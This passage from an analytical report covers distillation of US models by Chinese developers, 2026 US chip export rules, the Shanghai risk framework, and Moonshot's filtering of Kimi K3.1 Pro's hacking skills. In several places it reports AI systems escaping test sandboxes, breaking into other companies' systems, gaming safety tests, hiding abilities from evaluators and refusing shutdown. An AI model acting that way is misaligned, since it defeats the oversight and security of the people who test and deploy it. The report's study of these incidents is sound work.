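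Beijing had already called similar accusations from OpenAI and Anthropic baseless. A US official told Reuters that, at a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. DeepSeek had denied in its R1 paper that it deliberately added OpenAI's answers to the base model's training data. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its research.

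#### How much of the narrowing it explains

The same US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, AsiaOne reports, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

In October, DeepSeek researchers thought Chinese developers' lag could grow to nine months, from about three to six, if US companies shut off distillation completely. On that estimate, distillation saves Chinese developers three to six months. Parekh (2026) reports the researchers' estimate in *AI*, a newsletter article that summarises The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

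If more chips and better methods multiply a developer's effective compute by six each year, three to six months of progress equals a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. The gap between the two countries' training compute left a factor of about six unexplained. Distillation would explain part of this, leaving a factor of at least 2.5 to other causes, such as published research and the developers' own improvements.

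Yet Lee Kai-fu remembered a lag of six to nine months before R1. If ending distillation would bring back a nine-month lag, distillation could account for most of the narrowing since then, as the US official said. The two people would still be right that Chinese developers could stay within a year of the frontier largely through other means. This reasoning depends on a second-hand report of an informal estimate, but DeepSeek's researchers are in a better position than most to know what they would lose without distillation.

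### Whether a follower can overtake

The Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. A model that only imitates another cannot surpass it, and the leading developer will have a better model by the time the imitator catches up.

However, a student may outperform its teacher. Suppose a teacher has a 40% chance of solving each problem in a set. If the developer collects eight answers to each problem and keeps those that pass an automatic check, it will have a correct solution to about 98% of the problems. A student trained on these solutions could learn to solve more than 40% at the first attempt. The developer needs a reliable check, and gains nothing from problems that the teacher never solves.

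A student model can also have several teachers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies try to take the best capabilities of each US model. A student that matched one teacher at programming and another at mathematics would be stronger overall than either, even if its developer had discovered nothing new. But the Chinese models of 2026 were still well behind in several fields.

Other Chinese advances cannot have come from imitating another model's answers, because a model's answers reveal little about its design. These advances include V4 Pro's more efficient handling of long texts, Moonshot's new optimiser and R1-Zero's training without worked solutions. They are real contributions to AI research, though none has yet put a Chinese model ahead overall.

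Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most recent test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Moonshot released it in October, after US companies had begun to police distillation more aggressively, and attributed its improvement over K3 to more reinforcement learning. Moonshot may have collected outputs from American models before the crackdown, so the release date does not show how much K3.1 Pro relied on them. But a company that can improve its models through reinforcement learning can keep making progress without distillation, provided it has enough compute.

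### What changed in November

Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, which Parekh reports were vital to training K3. US rules restricted shipments of the best chips to Chinese companies but did not yet stop those companies from renting the same chips in a third country.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this route. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Bureau is part of the Commerce Department.

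The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions." The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

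This is a licence requirement rather than a ban. The Bureau will judge applications case by case, whereas its 2022 rules presumed denial for Chinese-owned chip factories. How much compute Chinese companies lose will therefore depend on how many licences the Bureau grants.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A company could run small projects below that threshold but could not train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips. The Bureau counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading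 one connected system over several sites.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. US-based companies can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

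#### What companies did beyond the law

According to Parekh, Nvidia announced on November 17 that it would stop all sales to China. The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026) mentions only a suspension of some shipments. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. Companies can reverse such decisions without a change in the law.

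US developers had acted earlier on distillation. Chinese researchers say that since September OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable models have given weaker answers to suspicious accounts and put a statistical fingerprint in their text. A fingerprint is a slight pattern in word choice that readers will not notice but a test on enough text can detect. It cannot stop a company from copying an answer, but it may help prove where the answer came from. Weaker answers reduce what a model trained on them can learn, but honest customers who look suspicious also get worse service.

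The measures had reached different stages by early December:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for new chips at data centres serving Chinese companies | In force since November 19 |
| Licences for data centres already serving them | Due by February 17, 2027 |
| Licences for advanced chips sent to the five countries | In force since November 19 |
| Trade restrictions on Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities | Announced November 23 |
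| Safeguards against distillation | Company practice since September |
| Nvidia's halt to China shipments | Company decision |
| Withdrawal of H200 licences | Not adopted |
| Further legislation, known as RASA and MATCH | Not yet law |

Megaspeed is a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group reports that the Commerce Department had delayed acting against the firm for months. The remote-access rule could still change, because the Bureau is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027.

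Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Chinese developers can also still lease compute through intermediaries, pay people to write training data, or distil open-weight US models, which nobody can withdraw.

### What the restrictions could do to the lag

The most widely repeated forecast, from researchers at DeepSeek, is a lag of nine months. Ahmed links a lag of that length to both export controls and the crackdown on distillation. But the researchers made their estimate in October, before the new rule. They assumed only that distillation would stop and did not account for the loss of rented chips.

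Rhodium Group's figures allow a rough estimate of that additional loss. Strict enforcement would double the US advantage in compute in 2027, from six times to 12. For a developer gaining sixfold a year, a doubling adds about four and a half months to the lag. But the same method predicts a present lag almost three times as long as the real one, so the true increase might be only a month and a half. Added to the nine months, this gives a lag of roughly ten and a half to 13 and a half months if the United States enforces its controls strictly and US developers stop distillation completely. Neither is certain, and the estimate is so rough that it mainly suggests the lag could exceed nine months.

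Any increase will take time to appear. Data centres can keep serving existing Chinese customers without a licence until February, and developers keep the answers they have already collected. Chinese models released in early 2027 will mostly reflect the compute and training data available before the restrictions. If a Chinese model matches Claude Fable 5 by March, as some have forecast, that will be little evidence of whether the restrictions work.

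The effect will also differ between companies. Moonshot, which made the leading Chinese model of the autumn, has abandoned a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Alibaba designs its own AI chips and has more money. It spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) on capital investment in the July–September quarter, 60% more than a year earlier (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, Associated Press). Even so, Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data-centre plans abroad. If Moonshot falls back and Alibaba does not, the gap between the best Chinese model and the frontier will grow less than the gap between Moonshot and the frontier.

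#### Three policy paths

Rhodium Group considers three directions for US policy. In the first, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent compute through the large US cloud providers, where Washington can supervise its use. In the second, the administration and Congress tighten and enforce controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The third is a "muddled path" between them, in which fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's technology advisers keep the United States from committing to either. Rhodium considers this third path the most likely but gives no figures.

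For the other two, the US advantage in 2030 depends heavily on how well China expands its own chip production:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised rentals | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese chip production, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a larger advantage. But the policy may affect how much China produces. If strict enforcement caused China to succeed in making chips at scale when it would otherwise have failed, the United States would have a larger lead in 2027, but its advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy.

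Whether that would be worthwhile depends on when the lead matters most. If fully automated AI research is near, as Anthropic believes, a lead in 2027 matters more than one in 2030. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expects more gradual progress, would rather keep China dependent on American chips.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts think the tighter restrictions reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. A company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips has to buy from Huawei, Alibaba or another Chinese supplier. Those purchases give the suppliers money for research and more customers to find faults in their software, which has been one of Huawei's main weaknesses.

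The extra incentive is probably smaller than this suggests. Beijing was already prioritizing self-reliance before the November rule, blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. China's lack of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory holds Huawei back, not a lack of customers. The rule also restricts Chinese designers' use of foreign factories, which closes off one way around SMIC's limits.

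The controls are therefore more likely to lead to better Chinese software within a few years than to the strong chip production in Rhodium's scenarios by 2030, unless China makes a breakthrough in lithography. Rhodium expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance even if Washington takes the middle path. That path could therefore give China time to build its own chip supply without gaining the United States much of a lead.

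## The Shanghai risk framework and present safety practice at Chinese developers

Restrictions on chips and distillation may change when a Chinese developer reaches parity, but not how carefully it tests a model or what it does when a test goes badly. The most detailed Chinese guidance on those decisions comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) then adapted it to open-weight models. Five of the paper's eight contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.ai, so one of the four main Chinese developers has now helped to write such guidance.

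### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

The Shanghai framework covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and broader risks to society. For the most serious dangers, it sets red lines, which are outcomes a developer must not allow, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger protections. Version 2.0 has red lines for hacking, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

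These lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation. The developer should restrict the release, and possibly the development, of a red-zone model.

To place a model in a zone, the developer considers the setting in which people will use it, who or what could cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software may belong in the yellow zone if only vetted security companies can use it, through a service that its developer monitors, but it may belong in the red zone if anyone can run it as an agent with open access to the internet.

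The developer should start this analysis before training, repeat it before release and monitor the model afterwards. For a yellow-zone model, the framework recommends checking users' identities, restricting the service's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy it. It also calls for risk committees, review boards and clear responsibility for decisions within the company.

Identity checks and filters work only while the developer runs the model. Tse and colleagues therefore want the developer of an open-weight model to test it in the most dangerous form an attacker could give it, for example by training a copy to stop refusing harmful requests and measuring what it can do. They also recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models because release is irreversible. Their version does not cover loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's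 weights increases that risk.

Tse and colleagues match the amount of testing to how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model that surpasses it needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, a model at parity needs standard tests, and one well below it needs only lighter checks. The disputes over how to measure the lag therefore affect how much testing a model needs. Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on one index and five months behind on another, so a developer in a hurry could choose the index that justified less testing. The thresholds also leave room for choice because they depend on an overall judgement rather than a fixed test for each factor.

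Developers are not required to follow either document, but Shanghai AI Laboratory has some influence over standards that could have more effect. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

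### What the laboratory's tests found

Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first tests under the framework in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were also in the green zone for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks.

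The laboratory published an update in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses harder hacking scenarios, tests how well models persuade one another, studies how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, and tries out countermeasures. It does not cover biological and chemical risks, where the first round had left the most doubt.

The 2025 result for hacking probably no longer holds for the best Chinese models. Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated attack on a company network. MiniMax, a smaller Shanghai developer, reported in December 2026 that its M4 model could break published cryptographic schemes, escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and attack the company's own infrastructure (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*).

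Concordia AI runs a separate platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

### Content rules and catastrophic risk

China's binding rules mostly concern content and user protection. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register with the authorities and complete a security assessment, which deals largely with illegal and politically sensitive output. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a newer regulation that forbids companies from offering minors virtual partners or family members. AI Safety in China also notes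 that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements.

Catastrophic risk appears mainly in non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 writes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It is separate from the Shanghai framework, despite the similar name. In the first version, from September 2024, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that version 2.0, released in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a guiding principle.

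Version 2.0 of the framework pairs risks with technical countermeasures and recommends a system for assessing AI safety, but Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, considers the science of such assessments immature in China and elsewhere. Carnegie also thinks the framework could preview technical standards and possibly regulation.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more concrete. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of test environments into real systems. It warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control, and calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks. It also covers hallucinations (made-up answers), illegal output, discrimination and misuse of personal data, and treats foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

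The internet regulator's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closest to imposing a specific duty to keep AI under control. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but the authorities have not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

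Official testing focuses heavily on everyday faults. The authorities began building a safety benchmark in July 2026 to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes another scheme, in which a state-affiliated research academy invites companies to register for assessment.

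#### The promises of 2024

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Z.ai joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in voluntarily committing to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Each company agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

In December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the safety commitments of China's AI industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open about their work. These commitments cover AI safety in general and contain no thresholds for catastrophic risk.

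The Seoul commitment was therefore the more demanding of the two, and Z.ai did not keep it. By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, it still had not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices.

### What the developers do

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the US evaluation organisation METR counted 12 developers with published frontier safety policies. None was Chinese, although the list included South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' G42.

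Ma reports in the Global Times that **DeepSeek** published a policy around the beginning of December 2026 setting out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks and imposing stricter safety requirements on the release of its most advanced models. The Global Times is a state-affiliated newspaper with an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible, and it is too early to tell whether DeepSeek would hold back a model because of the policy.

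Before that, DeepSeek's best safety documentation was in its R1 paper, which Tse and colleagues cite as good practice because it was peer-reviewed. DeepSeek published R1's weights even though the paper also supports Tse and colleagues' warning that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model more useful to someone planning harm.

**Alibaba** does safety work in both the team that builds the Qwen models and the company's security team. The Future of Life Institute found it more open than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. It also did better than expected on safety benchmarks. But the institute found no published framework or whistleblower policy.

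**Z.ai** has done more than the other three to involve outsiders before a release. Before giving wider access to GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It also held back the weights for two weeks for safety evaluations, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). A month earlier, CAISI, part of NIST, had found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, might be more resistant to jailbreaks and planted instructions than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, though people who run the model themselves can still get around its safeguards (NIST, 2026).

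The institute also credits Z.ai with procedures for responding to incidents and with precautions for models it uses internally. But it found no clear governance structure for safety and criticised the company for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance.

**Moonshot** made the most capable Chinese models of 2026, but the institute did not grade the company. The Straits Times reports that in August, Moonshot's K3 bypassed the sandbox in which UK AISI was testing it. Moonshot's clearest known precaution was to remove cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training in October.

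Two companies show that safety practice is also changing outside the main four Chinese developers. MiniMax disclosed M4's hacking abilities and strengthened its defences after seeing them. It left some abilities out of the public version and plans to offer them separately to a limited number of approved Chinese research institutions. Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department.

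### How US developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index includes three of the four main Chinese developers and five US ones:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F | C− | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D | D− | D− | F |
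| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | B | C | C− | D+ | F | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D | D | D | D− |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | D− | D− | F |

Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before June 3, 2026. They judged each company against fixed standards rather than its rivals, chose their own weights for the indicators, and explained their grades in writing. The institute then averaged their scores on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic scored 2.66, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. The grades predate GLM-5.3's staged release and DeepSeek's new policy.

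The gap is widest in risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing. All three Chinese developers got an F, while the three leading US developers each got a C+. The gap is much smaller for current harms, which include poor safety benchmark results, weak privacy and real incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba were only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead of Meta and xAI.

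This pattern matches Chinese regulation, which is stricter about content and user protection than about dangerous capabilities. The institute attributes much of the Chinese developers' rating to their regulatory environment rather than their own initiative. If so, a state mandate might quickly improve their practice on catastrophic risk, but without a mandate it might remain weak at companies that have no other reason to act.

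#### Failures in the United States

US developers set a poor standard for comparison. None scored higher than D+ on existential safety, and xAI scored lower overall than both Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold, and some made a pause depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. The institute also faults the US developers' frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear rule about who decides.

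Better procedures did not prevent serious incidents either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a US platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the intrusion because the safeguards on leading US models made them refuse to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had added safeguards to Fable 5 before releasing it to the public, but in June, within days of the release, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, citing national security.

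US developers still have practices that most Chinese developers lack. They publish longer evaluations, let outsiders test models before release, and set written rules that critics can judge them by. Because Anthropic had published a pledge, for example, critics can show that the company later weakened it. A company with no framework can't be shown to have broken one, so a list of known failures will tend to make the more open companies look worse.

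### Whether the gap is only one of disclosure

Most of this evidence comes from what companies publish. A developer that tests its models carefully but keeps the results private could still get an F. Chinese developers have reasons to withhold results, since details of a model's hacking ability could embarrass the authorities or strengthen the US case for tighter controls.

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, but acknowledged that companies might have tested them privately.

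The 3.6% figure probably makes practice look worse than it is. The companies in the count released about 95 models each on average, most of which were not flagships, and a minor variant of an existing model may not need a full set of tests. A fairer measure would count only each company's most capable models and compare them with US ones. The timing is harder to excuse, because outsiders cannot use results that appear after launch to decide whether a model is safe to release, and for open-weight models the results come too late to stop the release.

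The index also depends on disclosure. Its reviewers worked largely from public information, supplemented by a survey that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Z.ai did answer, yet its overall score was only 0.01 points above Alibaba's. If Chinese developers were doing a great deal of unpublished safety work, one might expect Z.ai's answers to have given it a clearer lead. This single comparison is weak evidence, because Z.ai may have done less than Alibaba in other areas.

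Tests of the models are better evidence because they do not depend on what a developer chooses to publish. In CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied far more often than the US models, and in the joint UK and US assessment, the safeguards on Moonshot's K3 did not restrain it. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have known about these weaknesses from private tests, but they did not fix them before release, so this part of the gap reflects weaker safeguards and not just less disclosure.

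Outside tests are limited because models can recognise them and may then behave better than they would in real use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went within a few months from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as US models. The reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, described a test scenario as probably fictional. Good results are therefore weaker evidence than bad ones for developers in both countries, and a failed test such as R1-0528's is hard to dismiss.

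It is harder to tell how much Chinese developers measure dangerous capabilities, because a company can test for them without changing how its model behaves. MiniMax's results for M4 show that at least one developer looks for severe hacking abilities and finds them. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. But the research groups are concentrated at universities, so the increase is weak evidence about what developers do.

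Limited disclosure therefore probably explains some of the Chinese developers' low grades for risk assessment, but very little of the weakness in their safeguards. Even if the developers tested thoroughly in private, outsiders could not check whether the tests were hard enough or whether a bad result had delayed a release, and other developers could not learn from what went wrong.

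## Kimi K3.1 Pro and whether safety practice improves before parity

Before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it measured how well the model could attack software, removed training material that had contributed to that ability, and measured again. Few developers have reported doing this with an open-weight model. Moonshot has made the strongest Chinese models since July, so its conduct is a useful guide to whether precautions are improving as Chinese developers approach parity.

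### What Moonshot removed and what remained

K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning. As Moonshot scaled up this training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Andreas Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), a newsletter article on the launch, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security-related material in mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training on text and its final practice on tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

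To measure the effect, it used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with their defences switched on. An agent receives the program, its source code and a short hint. It solves a task if, within three attempts, it can run code of its own choosing on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

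| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

K3.1 Pro scored 48 points more than K3. It would have scored 57 points more with the security material, so removing that material prevented about a sixth of the increase. Measured by the odds of solving a task, which rise steeply as scores approach 100%, the removal prevented more than half of the increase.

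Both figures may overstate the effect. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 19, 17 and 18). If the test had 21 tasks, the removal lowered the model's score by only two tasks, which could be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the released model's ten-task lead over K3. The percentages would also fit a test with 42 or 63 tasks, which would make the removal's effect more certain. Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

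An attacker isn't limited to three attempts, and could also make up for a loss of this size by trying more often. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, 81% within three attempts would mean about 42% per attempt, and the released model would reach about 94% within five. Extra attempts would help less than this in practice because real tasks differ in difficulty.

Anyone with the weights can also train the model further. Moonshot has not reported whether this would restore what it removed, a test that Tse and colleagues recommend for open-weight models. Earlier research suggests that the effects of filtering can survive further training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the initial training of models with about seven billion parameters. The models still lacked much of that knowledge after 10,000 steps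 of further training on such text. But much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which is harder to leave out than facts about pathogens. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro from K3, so its filtering did not cover the earliest stage of training.

#### Independent tests

Outside testers also found a large net rise in hacking ability. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, up from 41% for K3. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 57%, although it beat K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test.

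UK AISI then tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated company networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026), published on December 8, compares it with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. According to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026), K3.1 Pro completed a 23-step attack on one network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. Neither model could complete an attack on the hardest network. UK AISI did not test exploit writing, the skill that Moonshot had measured. Its results still show that K3.1 Pro can carry out a long attack on its own, even after the filtering.

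K3.1 Pro refused none of these tasks, and the testers did not need a jailbreak. K3's safeguards had not stopped offensive tasks in July either. Unlike filtering, which limits a model's capabilities, refusal training limits which requests it complies with, and there is no sign that Moonshot improved refusals between the two models. Moonshot may have considered refusals pointless for open weights, since users can train them away. But UK AISI accessed K3.1 Pro through an online service, where a developer can enforce refusals and monitor for abuse.

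#### A release rule that depends on closed models

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open weights. Moonshot did not claim to have made the model harmless. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. UK AISI's results are consistent with that claim, because Mythos 5 came out about four and a half months before K3.1 Pro.

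This standard limits how soon an open model may follow a closed one, but not how dangerous the open model may be. If US developers released a model that could help with far worse attacks, Moonshot could publish an open equivalent a few months later and still meet its standard, even though the open model would lack the US model's safeguards.

The standard would be harder to meet near parity, because a Chinese model that equalled the best US models in hacking would not be three months behind them. Moonshot would have to remove more of the model's hacking ability, keep the weights private for a time, or abandon the standard. Moonshot did not face that choice with K3.1 Pro, so the release is weak evidence of what it would do at parity.

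### What could raise practice as capability rises

Moonshot's behaviour changed between July and October. UK AISI and CAISI first published their assessment of K3 on July 23, and Moonshot released the weights four days later, as planned. In August, K3 escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online, which brought the company more scrutiny. Criticism may have prompted the filtering, but Moonshot had other reasons to act, including pressure from governments.

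Regulators probably have the most influence. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, describes Chinese frontier developers as generally treating safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own.

The Commerce Ministry proposed new export controls on October 16, a week before K3.1 Pro's launch. The controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware, and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft came too late to shape the model's training, but the authorities had discussed limits on foreign access to China's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, offers simpler licensing for open-source exports,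 and leaves out technology that is already public.

These controls could discourage a developer from publishing a model with strong hacking skills. But they are meant to stop sensitive technology from reaching foreigners, and a company could comply by keeping the model in China without testing it any better.

Courts add a weaker incentive. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court under which a provider of AI software is liable for harm only if it is at fault. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care for developers and providers. A developer with records of careful testing should find it easier to defend itself. But holding a company responsible is much harder when an attacker abroad has altered a model the company published.

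**Domestic incidents** can prompt a fast response. When security problems arose with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on a user's computer, people forwarded one warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat. China's national cyber-emergency team has since issued guidance for users, companies, cloud providers and developers, according to AI Safety in China. TC260 drafted a guide covering the agent from installation to removal, and the AI industry alliance ran security tests focused on cloud providers.

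All of this concerns how people run existing agents. If someone used a Chinese model in a serious attack on a Chinese company, developers might face similar pressure to improve how they test models before release, but that improvement would come after the harm.

Customers abroad reward some kinds of safety more than others. They notice false answers, and on Moonshot's own stress test, the share of false claims in its models' answers fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro, while hacking ability rose. Some customers prefer weaker safeguards, as Hugging Face did when US models refused to help it investigate an intrusion. Customers abroad could demand evidence that models have been tested for dangerous capabilities, but there is little sign that they do.

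**Safety methods published by others** make improvement easier. Moonshot could read about data filtering before it tried it, and the Shanghai framework gives developers a ready-made process. A company that can learn quickly from a rival's technical report can also learn from the rival's safety research, but it still needs a reason to spend time and money on safety.

**Researchers' own concern** could be that reason, though outsiders can rarely observe it. Concordia AI published a September article on whether it is safe to publish China's best models. Moonshot chose to publish the 90.5% score, which revealed how dangerous its model could have been. That suggests some people at the company take the risk seriously, although the disclosure also brought favourable headlines.

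### What could hold it back

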